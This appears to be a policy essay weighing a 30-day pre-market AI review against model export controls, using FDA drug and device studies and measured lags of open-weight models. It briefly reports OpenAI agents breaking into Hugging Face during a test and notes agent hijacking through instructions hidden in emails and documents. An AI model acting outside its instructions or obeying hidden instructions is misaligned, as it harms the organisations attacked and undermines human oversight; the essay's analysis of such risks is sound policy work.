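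Peltzman concluded that the law harmed patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases would have. He thought doctors and patients already abandoned useless drugs quickly, so they learned little from the new trials.

His critics pointed out that the number of new drugs began to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries. The thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, made drug companies more careful everywhere. A simple count of new drugs also treats a minor variation on an old antibiotic as equal to a major new treatment.

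Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas partly addressed this problem in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which had not passed the same law. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. They estimated that the American law roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug, which is a large effect but much smaller than the raw American decline would suggest.

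Peltzman was probably wrong that the market had already dealt with useless drugs. When the government reviewed 3,443 products that had gone on sale between 1938 and 1962, it found 1,051 of them ineffective.

The cost Peltzman measured came mostly from years of clinical trials. AI developers already run most of the tests a regulator would want to see, and those tests take weeks. His result is a reason to be wary of a law that requires evidence nobody knows how to produce cheaply, but it is a poor basis for estimating the cost of a 30-day review.

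### Speeding the review up again

The 1992 fee program, which set target dates for FDA decisions on drugs, partly reversed the experiment. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs under this program was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies together. They converted this to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, at $100,000 per year, and estimated that unsafe drugs took away at most about 56,000. Although the gain in life-years was not measured from how long patients lived, the comparison strongly favors faster review unless the estimate of harm is far too low.

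Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later wrote about an "FDA for AI," worried about that harm. With Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, he studied drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines. They first reported that 14 percent of these drugs later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. The FDA found mistakes in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter corrected them and complained that the FDA's own records also had errors.

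In the corrected figures, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline had a severe problem, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others. A severe problem meant the drug left the market or the FDA gave it a "black box" warning, its strongest. The percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors could change the result considerably.

Part of the gap may arise because difficult drugs take longer to review, which makes them more likely to reach the deadline, and may also be more dangerous. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tried to account for this by covering a longer period and matching similar drugs. They again found that decisions clustered just before the deadline and that those approvals had more problems later. They suspected that reviewers had too little time at the end to work out labels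 and plans for managing risks. FDA economists replied in Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli's *Time Enough for Safety*, so the agency never accepted the finding.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged that deadlines might still bring net benefits, and Philipson's estimate suggests that they did. An AI regulator with a 30-day limit should still expect to make some of its worst decisions just before the deadline. It could reduce this risk by agreeing on safeguards and terms of use early, since these seem to suffer when reviewers hurry.

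### First movers and small firms

Delay costs most when it falls on the company that goes first. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied high-risk medical devices and found that the first device of a new kind spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in approval than later ones, which implies about 28 months for the first and 21 for the others. Stern estimated that the extra wait added at least 7 percent to the total cost of bringing such a device to market. The data covered approvals from 1977 to 2007, according to an early abstract of the paper.

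The delay had little to do with how new the technology was. Publishing objective guidelines for the kind of device under review helped speed up reviews. A regulator seems to waste a lot of a pioneer's time by working out what to ask during the application.

This result transfers well to AI. The first developer to reach a new level of ability would face a regulator that had no test for it, and its rivals would get a quicker review once the test existed. If developers expect that, some may prefer to come second.

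Approval delays cost device makers more because their patents keep running while they wait. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of European rules, describes a model in which three extra years of protection for high-risk devices would raise development effort by about 13 percent, though that number depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Frontier developers depend less on patents than on being a few months ahead of competitors, and that advantage also shrinks during a review.

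*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studied types of medical device that the FDA moved into a less strictly regulated class. Some, such as soft contact lenses worn during the day, moved from full approval to the easier clearance process. Others, such as ventilator tubing, moved from clearance to little more than registration. Rogers compared them with similar types that the FDA left alone or moved later.

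| Outcome | From full approval to clearance | From clearance to registration |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | At least 140 percent more | 62 percent more, not significant in the preferred comparison |
| New companies entering | 600 percent more, by device submissions | 72 percent more, by patents |
| Price of related medical procedures | Little change | 32 percent lower |
| Reported hospitalizations | Possible increase, not statistically significant | 61 to 71 percent lower in most comparisons |

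The percentages make the effects look larger than they are because the starting numbers are small. The 600 percent rise in new entrants started from about one company per device type every ten years. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, gave the results as absolute numbers. The first change added about 15 patents a year to a base of 8, and 2.3 new devices a year to a base of 0.5. These are still big effects, but Fiedler called the safety results for the first change mixed and "somewhat noisy."

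Safety appeared to improve after the second change, even though the FDA had stopped checking the devices. Rogers argues that the risk of lawsuits made manufacturers more careful once they lost some legal protection that FDA clearance had given them. Larger companies improved most, which fits this explanation because a small company can escape a large judgment by going bankrupt.

Most of this evidence concerns mature products. Doctors had used the devices for years, so the FDA knew how they failed before it relaxed the rules. Rogers does not claim that the results apply to radically new technology. For AI, the results support a lighter review for models no more capable than ones the public has used safely for some time, but they don't support dropping the first review of a model with a new dangerous ability.

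### When testing creates a market

Approval can also help innovation. If customers cannot tell a good new product from a bad one, they may refuse to buy either, and companies then have little reason to invent the good one. An approval test that companies cannot fake solves this problem by showing customers which products are good.

Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, found evidence for this in coronary stents, small tubes that hold a heart artery open. In the years they studied, the European Union mainly required manufacturers to show that a stent was safe, while the FDA also required large trials to show that it worked. Companies usually sold a stent in Europe first, so the economists could observe how European doctors used it while the American trial was still running.

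Europeans had much more choice than Americans, because on average 49 percent of the stents they used were not yet available in the United States. When a new stent was going through American trials, European doctors used it cautiously at first, and its use grew and settled over about two years. Other new stents did not follow this pattern. Doctors learned a great deal from the trial results and almost nothing from ordinary use.

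Grennan and Town estimated that without trials hardly any patients would have chosen a stent. They also estimated that the best policy would have required at least seven more months of testing than Europe did, and that American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one. They took the supply of inventions as given, so their estimate leaves out stents that companies never developed because trials were too expensive. Peltzman's complaint was largely about products that were never developed for this reason.

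The argument is weaker for an AI model's usefulness, because a programmer can try a new model for an hour and learn whether it writes better code than the old one, while a doctor can't judge a stent that way. But customers have a much harder time judging claims about security and misuse. A hospital deciding whether to let a model handle its records would probably value an official test if it trusted the tester. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro looked stronger on the developer's chosen benchmarks than on independent ones suggests that business customers could also benefit from independent testing.

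The stent study also contains the best economic case for monitoring after release. Grennan and Town estimated that dropping trials before sale would have raised the total benefit by 24 percent if doctors had learned as much from products on sale as from trials, at little extra cost. AI developers can learn from use much faster than stent makers because their servers can log every request. But that learning is useful only for harms that appear gradually, because a regulator would have no time to learn from the logs if a model helped someone release a pathogen.

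### Delay, uncertainty and the 30-day review

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, makes the general case against approval in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. He wrote it after Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, raised the idea of requiring developers to prove their models safe. Castro argues that federal reviews are too slow for models that change every few months, citing the five to nine years it takes to certify a new aircraft. He also thinks officials would use the power politically, and that foreign developers would keep releasing models while American developers waited. He would give CAISI more money to test models in cooperation with the companies.

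The aircraft comparison is misleading, because manufacturers are still designing and building the plane for much of those five to nine years. But his point about speed is right. If a new model would lead the market for six months and a regulator takes three months to review it, the developer loses half the period in which the model is worth most.

A shorter review costs a developer less if its rivals face it too. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $200 million a month more than its old one until a rival caught up six months later. If only this developer waits 30 days, it loses one of those six months, or $200 million. If the rival also has to wait 30 days, the lead still lasts six months, and the developer earns nearly the same total, starting a month later. Users get every model a month late, but the delay does not grow with each generation unless developers need to see how one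 model does in public before they train the next.

A Chinese company selling outside the United States, however, does not have to wait for an American review, so American developers would lose some business under a licensing law that covers their foreign sales, as they do under an export control. Congress could reduce the loss by letting developers sell abroad during the review, but that would make little sense if the danger is that foreigners will misuse the model.

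| Cost | Export control on a model | Pre-market approval | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost foreign sales | Main cost, and highest when the rule covers allies | Limited to business lost to rivals that do not wait | Satellites; Crosignani and colleagues |
| Delay at home | None on paper; total if the developer shuts off everyone | Main cost, and highest for the first model of its kind | Stern; Rogers |
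| Uncertainty | High with a private letter, lower with a published rule | High with secret tests, lower with published ones | Nvidia's China chips; Stern |

Changes to export controls can hurt even a company that tries to follow them, as Nvidia's experience in China shows. After the October 2022 rules, Nvidia designed two chips that stayed within the new limits, but a year later BIS changed the limits to cover them. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 the U.S. government required a license for that too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for chips it could no longer sell. The government relaxed the rule that summer, but by then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and the customers did not return. Nvidia lost engineering time and inventory as well as sales.

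Investors seem to notice this kind of risk. In *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that mutual funds holding affected suppliers' stocks became more volatile and earned less. The funds' managers responded by selling shares in exporters to China. If investors came to see frontier models as products that the government might withdraw at any time, developers would probably have to pay more for capital.

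The technology policy newsletter Out of Control opposes licensing, but its article *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* argues that the June order against Anthropic was worse. The article compares the order to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without saying why, and predicts that companies would "slow-walk new models" if such orders continued. A review known to take 30 days would at least let a developer plan its launch, sign contracts and reserve computing power for the right date.

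That argument is sensible, but it depends on more than the number of days. The June controls lasted 18 days, less than a 30-day review. If one release in ten led to an order of that length, developers would lose an average of 1.8 days per release, against 30 under a review of every model. The review would therefore hinder innovation less only if unpredictable orders do enough damage in other ways, for example by making customers reluctant to build on a model or investors reluctant to fund the next one. Nvidia's experience makes that quite likely. The review also has to replace the threat of sudden orders, because otherwise developers would face both the 30-day wait and the risk of an order afterwards.

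The June shutdown is hard to use as evidence. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so there was no normal level of sales to compare with. Out of Control says millions of people were using the product, and Legion LegalTech called its loss "existential" in its lawsuit, but neither statement measures lost revenue or delayed research.

The shutdown lasted eighteen days, or 4.9 percent of a year. For every $1 billion that the two models would have earned in a year of steady sales, it cost Anthropic about $49 million, less whatever customers spent on its older models in the meantime. Customers who left permanently would add to the loss. A study of how many customers came back in July would measure the cost of uncertainty better than anything the companies said in June.

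### Does licensing protect the largest developers?

Out of Control quotes David Sacks, the presidential adviser who defended the June order, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He means that a large company may welcome rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Out of Control suggests that Anthropic will use the June order to argue for the licensing system it already wanted.

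Evidence from medical devices supports the worry that pre-market approval burdens small and inexperienced companies most. When the FDA replaced full approval with clearance, the companies with the least FDA experience increased their submissions by about 850 percent, compared with about 50 percent for the most experienced. The smallest companies also had the largest increase in patents. Rogers cites a survey in which the FDA-related costs of a new device averaged $75 million under full approval and $24 million under clearance. A large manufacturer can spread that expense over many products and use what it learns from one application in later ones.

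The direct cost of a review is unlikely to keep anyone out of frontier AI development. A developer that spends $100 million on a training run could pay a review fee of $3.3 million, which a well-funded testing agency might need per model. Training costs already protect the largest developers from competition far more than a fee of that size would. A threshold based on computing or spending would exempt most startups.

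The delay favors large companies more than the fee does. Google can keep selling its previous model during a review, while a startup whose only model is under review has nothing to sell. If the startup spends $20 million a month on staff and computers, a 30-day review costs it $20 million in addition to the fee, and a 90-day review costs $60 million. Startups crossing the threshold for the first time would be hit hardest, since they would also have no experience with the regulator. Developers of open-weight models would have trouble paying for repeated applications, because they often earn little from the models themselves.

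Secret rules, such as those of the current voluntary review, make this worse. Publishing the tests would help newcomers more than lowering the fee would, and would probably also speed up reviews, as guidelines did for medical devices.

Export controls affect competition differently. When the government restricts one company by letter, that company's customers move to its rivals, which may be just as large. In June, OpenAI could have gained from Anthropic's shutdown, but two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit its own release. A general rule requiring identity checks would be easier to follow for big cloud companies, which already verify many business customers, than for a small developer selling access through its own website.

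A small developer whose model crosses the same danger threshold as Google's needs the same review, and the government could pay for the first one. Exempting small developers and relying on lawsuits would work less well, because the makers of lightly regulated devices that became safer were mainly those with enough money to lose. A startup worth $50 million has little reason to worry about the difference between causing $100 million in damage and causing $10 billion, since either would bankrupt it.

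## Which tool does more for security?

Lost sales and delayed products may be justified if a rule prevents enough harm, and that depends on where the harm would come from. A foreign intelligence service could use a frontier model to break into American networks. A criminal or terrorist could use one from anywhere, including inside the United States. A model could also do damage on its own by acting outside its instructions. Pre-market licensing can help address all three threats. Export control deals almost entirely with foreign users, though it can cut them off within hours.

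### Spies, criminals and runaway agents

Export law works best against foreign organizations that buy openly. It can stop a supplier from selling a Chinese defense contractor access to a model. An intelligence service can get around the law in other ways, such as using stolen accounts or stealing the weights, so the law is weakest against the users who worry officials most. It still makes their work harder, because an agency that relies on fraudulent accounts can lose them at any time.

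Once a regulator approves a model for release, both spies and programmers can open an account. Licensing therefore helps against foreign governments only through its conditions, such as requirements to protect the weights or check who the customers are. Neither licensing nor export controls can stop a government from using a model that its own companies have trained.

The case for licensing is stronger when the attacker is a criminal or terrorist. An export control does nothing about an extremist who is an American citizen. Before the public gets access to a model, a licensing law can require the developer to show that its safeguards work against people of any nationality who want help with an attack.

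But a licensing law can't put safeguards on a foreign open-weight model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the test. Anyone who runs a private copy can remove the remaining refusals. Even if an American regulator rejected GLM-5.2, the extremist could still download it from a foreign website.

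Export controls do little when a model acts outside its instructions, because the user's nationality hardly matters. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were working on a test inside an American company, so no export license would have stopped them. A licensing law could have required better containment, but only if it covered internal use. A law that applied only at release would depend on tests of how models behave, which so far give conflicting results. Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body would at least test for "deception" and agentic risks, as well as hacking and biology, according to TechCentral.

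| Threat | Export control on a model | Pre-market licensing | What neither reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign military or intelligence service | Stops open purchases; weak against stolen accounts | Can require protection of the weights and customer checks | Models the country trains itself |
| Criminal or terrorist abroad | Stops people who sign up under their own names | Requires safeguards against every user | Foreign open-weight models |
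| Criminal or terrorist in the United States | Nothing, if the person is a citizen | Requires safeguards against every user | Foreign open-weight models |
| Model acting outside its instructions | Nothing | Conduct tests; containment, if the law covers training and internal use | Models that foreign companies develop and run abroad |

### How far behind are the open models?

Both tools lose much of their value once anyone can download an equally capable model, so the timing matters a great deal. CAISI has measured how far Chinese models trail American ones. AISI (in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*) and the research institute Epoch AI instead compared open models with closed ones. The best open models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap.

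| Measured by | Ability | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Five fields combined | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long attacks on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
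| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the model's chance of success depends on the difference between them. A 400-point higher ability score multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If DeepSeek's model would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

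By this method, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, the lag appeared to be only two months. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust, partly because CAISI kept some of its tests private. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, likewise suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

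AISI's range of four to seven months is for the best open model it tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the simulated network. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier in hacking even when it came out. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed.

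Epoch's general index shows the opposite trend, with its estimate rising from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The difference is small, and the two organizations measured different things. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), in The Business Times, reports Bloomberg Intelligence's claim that the best Chinese model was only 3 percent behind its American rivals in October. That figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one public benchmark, without converting the 2.3-point difference into months. Only three of the top 15 models on that benchmark were Chinese.

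### What four to eight months would buy

Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate of how long open-weight models take to match the most capable model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same range, based on external data. If an American developer finishes a model on January 1 that can hack better than any other, this estimate implies that an open-weight model with the same ability will appear between May 1 and September 1.

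A perfect export control would keep foreigners from having that ability only until the open model came out, a delay of four to eight months at most. A 30-day review would move the American release to January 31. If the open model still came out on the same date, the review would shorten the developer's lead from four months to three, or from eight to seven, a loss of between an eighth and a quarter.

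During those 30 days, the review also keeps the model from everyone outside it, including foreign attackers. The export control adds another three to seven months in which Americans have the model and foreigners don't. If the government uses only the export control, it gives up tested safeguards against domestic attackers. Applying an export control to every new model could keep foreign users permanently a few months behind.

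The example assumes that nobody evades the control. An intelligence service that gets in through a stolen account is delayed by days instead of months. The example also assumes that foreign attackers have to wait for the open release, but a Chinese military unit might be able to use a Chinese company's model before the company publishes it. Other attackers could have to wait longer if Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models openly. Epoch's data already list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through an API.

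The assumption of comparability is the most likely to fail. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July, about three months after Claude Mythos Preview, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with the leading American models. In the 32-step attack on a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps, which suggests a lag of five to six months.

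In the exploit tests, the best American models took full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never did. By July, open models had nearly caught up at attacking small, badly defended networks, but not at attacking hardened software. AISI also warns that it cannot predict from its estimates when an open model will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

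The remaining assumption is that rivals work at the same speed whether or not the American model is on sale. If they learn partly by copying its answers, delaying the release also delays them. If the review delays rivals by a share s of its 30 days, it shortens the lead by (1 − s) × 30 days. With s at one half, that is 15 days, or between a sixteenth and an eighth of the lead. If rivals could do nothing until the release, the review would not shorten the lead at all.

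Once the lead ends, attackers also get a much cheaper tool. AISI estimates that a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though V4 Pro didn't get as far into the network.

### Defenders need the model too

AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A rule that also takes the model away from defenders wastes that time. The June order did this to organizations using Mythos 5 to fix software. Approved American organizations waited two weeks, or 6 to 12 percent of a four-to-eight-month lead, and foreign ones waited longer.

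After a defender finds a flaw, the software's maker also has to write a fix, and users have to install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. The developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received the update. A frontier model that finds hundreds of flaws could therefore help attackers if makers publish fixes faster than they deliver them.

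Dean Ball argues in his Hyperdimensional post that the defensive benefits of frontier AI come only from distributing it broadly. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents gives this some support. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He is probably right about hospitals. Most of them depend on their software suppliers to fix flaws, so early access for the suppliers is more urgent than access for everyone.

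Staged release is the obvious way to help defenders without arming attackers. The developer gives the model to vetted security teams and software makers first, and to the public only after the regulator finishes its tests. In the example, the defenders would start on January 1 and get the full four to eight months. The current American review doesn't guarantee this, because the government's 30 days can come before even the trusted partners get the model. Letting some of those partners in during the review would have few drawbacks and let them start up to a month sooner.

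Either tool can produce a staged release. The Commerce Department did this in June with a list of exempt organizations, and a licensing regulator could do it by approving limited use first. The difficult decision is how long to make the list. A longer list increases the risk of a leak. If each organization had a hypothetical 1 percent chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63 percent with 100 organizations and about 87 percent with 200. But a list of only the largest companies leaves out many of the people who maintain widely used software.

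### Allies and the off switch

The June list contained only American organizations, which was bad for security as well as diplomacy. A flaw in a German company's software can let attackers into an American factory that uses it. The company is less likely to find the flaw if it has to wait for an open model, which attackers will have too.

President Macron of France raised a broader objection at a G7 summit lunch that month with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The National Law Review, he argued that if Washington could cut off access to American models overnight, both the American AI companies and the countries that build on their products would suffer.

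Allies have few alternatives to American frontier AI. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, according to The National Law Review, and France's Mistral is the only developer elsewhere that people regularly describe as close to the frontier. More than a third of the national AI projects that build on open models use American ones. South Korea reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national program for using components that were not independent enough.

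The moves to Alibaba's Qwen in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are weak evidence about the effects of the June order, because both came before it and Qwen is cheap and good. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of relying on frontier models could be losing to cheaper, open ones anyway. But the order gave governments already considering a switch another reason to make one, since no one else can shut off a model that runs on a government's own computers.

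A move to Chinese models could weaken allied security by making agent hijacking easier, in which an attacker hides instructions in the email or documents an AI agent reads. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known hijacking attack in CAISI's tests, but when CAISI used an automated system to search for new ones, GLM-5.2 was hijacked sooner than the American closed models were. A ministry that ran its office agents on GLM-5.2 would therefore be somewhat easier to break into.

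Licensing would be less divisive, because a bank in Paris would wait for approval alongside a bank in Chicago, but it would not end the dependence. TechCentral, a South African publication, points out that Hassabis's plan gives no African government a voice in the body that would decide which models reach its market, and concludes that "a smoother gate is still a gate." The plan would also leave the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged, so allies would still have to worry about another letter like the one in June.

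### Would a license help China catch up?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei favors slowing down but accepts that American companies can do so only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. If they slow down more than that, he writes, Chinese projects "will pull ahead" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). Hassabis's plan has a similar weakness, because it would apply to models from every country but includes no way to make Chinese developers submit theirs.

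This worry seems exaggerated for a 30-day review before release. The developer's own researchers can keep working with the model while officials test it, and the Pentagon could use it too. The country loses a month of public use, which matters to the economy but not much to a military contest.

A license that covers internal use could reduce the lead over China far more. Amodei proposes a 60-to-90-day wait before a much more capable model helps build the next one. If Chinese developers ignored that wait, each pause could use up between a quarter of the lead (60 of 240 days) and three quarters of it (90 of 120 days). Two 90-day pauses would exceed a four-month lead, and the licensing country would then need either a longer lead or an agreement with China. A pause might still be worthwhile if the new model were dangerous enough, but its supporters should account for the lost lead.

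Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to feel safe regulating, and none had a clear answer. Qian concludes that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against any limit on speed, however far behind China is. The criticism is fair, and politicians who use the argument should say how many months would be enough. An eight-month lead is clearly long enough to allow for a 30-day review.

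Export controls on chips might offset some of the delay from licensing. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, compared with three to six months earlier in the autumn. It cited tighter limits on rented chips, which had reportedly made Zhipu postpone releases, and better defenses against distillation. If the lead grew from six months to nine, the extra three months would cover three 30-day reviews. But this is a forecast, and other measurements conflict with it. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes a tally by the engineer Sebastian Raschka in which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an American model only 64 days older.

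Releasing a model too early can also help rivals, because weak safeguards let them collect more of its answers to train on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this kind of copying, called distillation, may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on exploits. A model trained on another's permitted answers might pick up its programming skill but little of the hacking that the safeguards block. The evidence is thin, because the joint assessment was preliminary and estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. If the explanation is right, a month spent strengthening safeguards before release could protect more of the American lead in hacking than the delay would lose.
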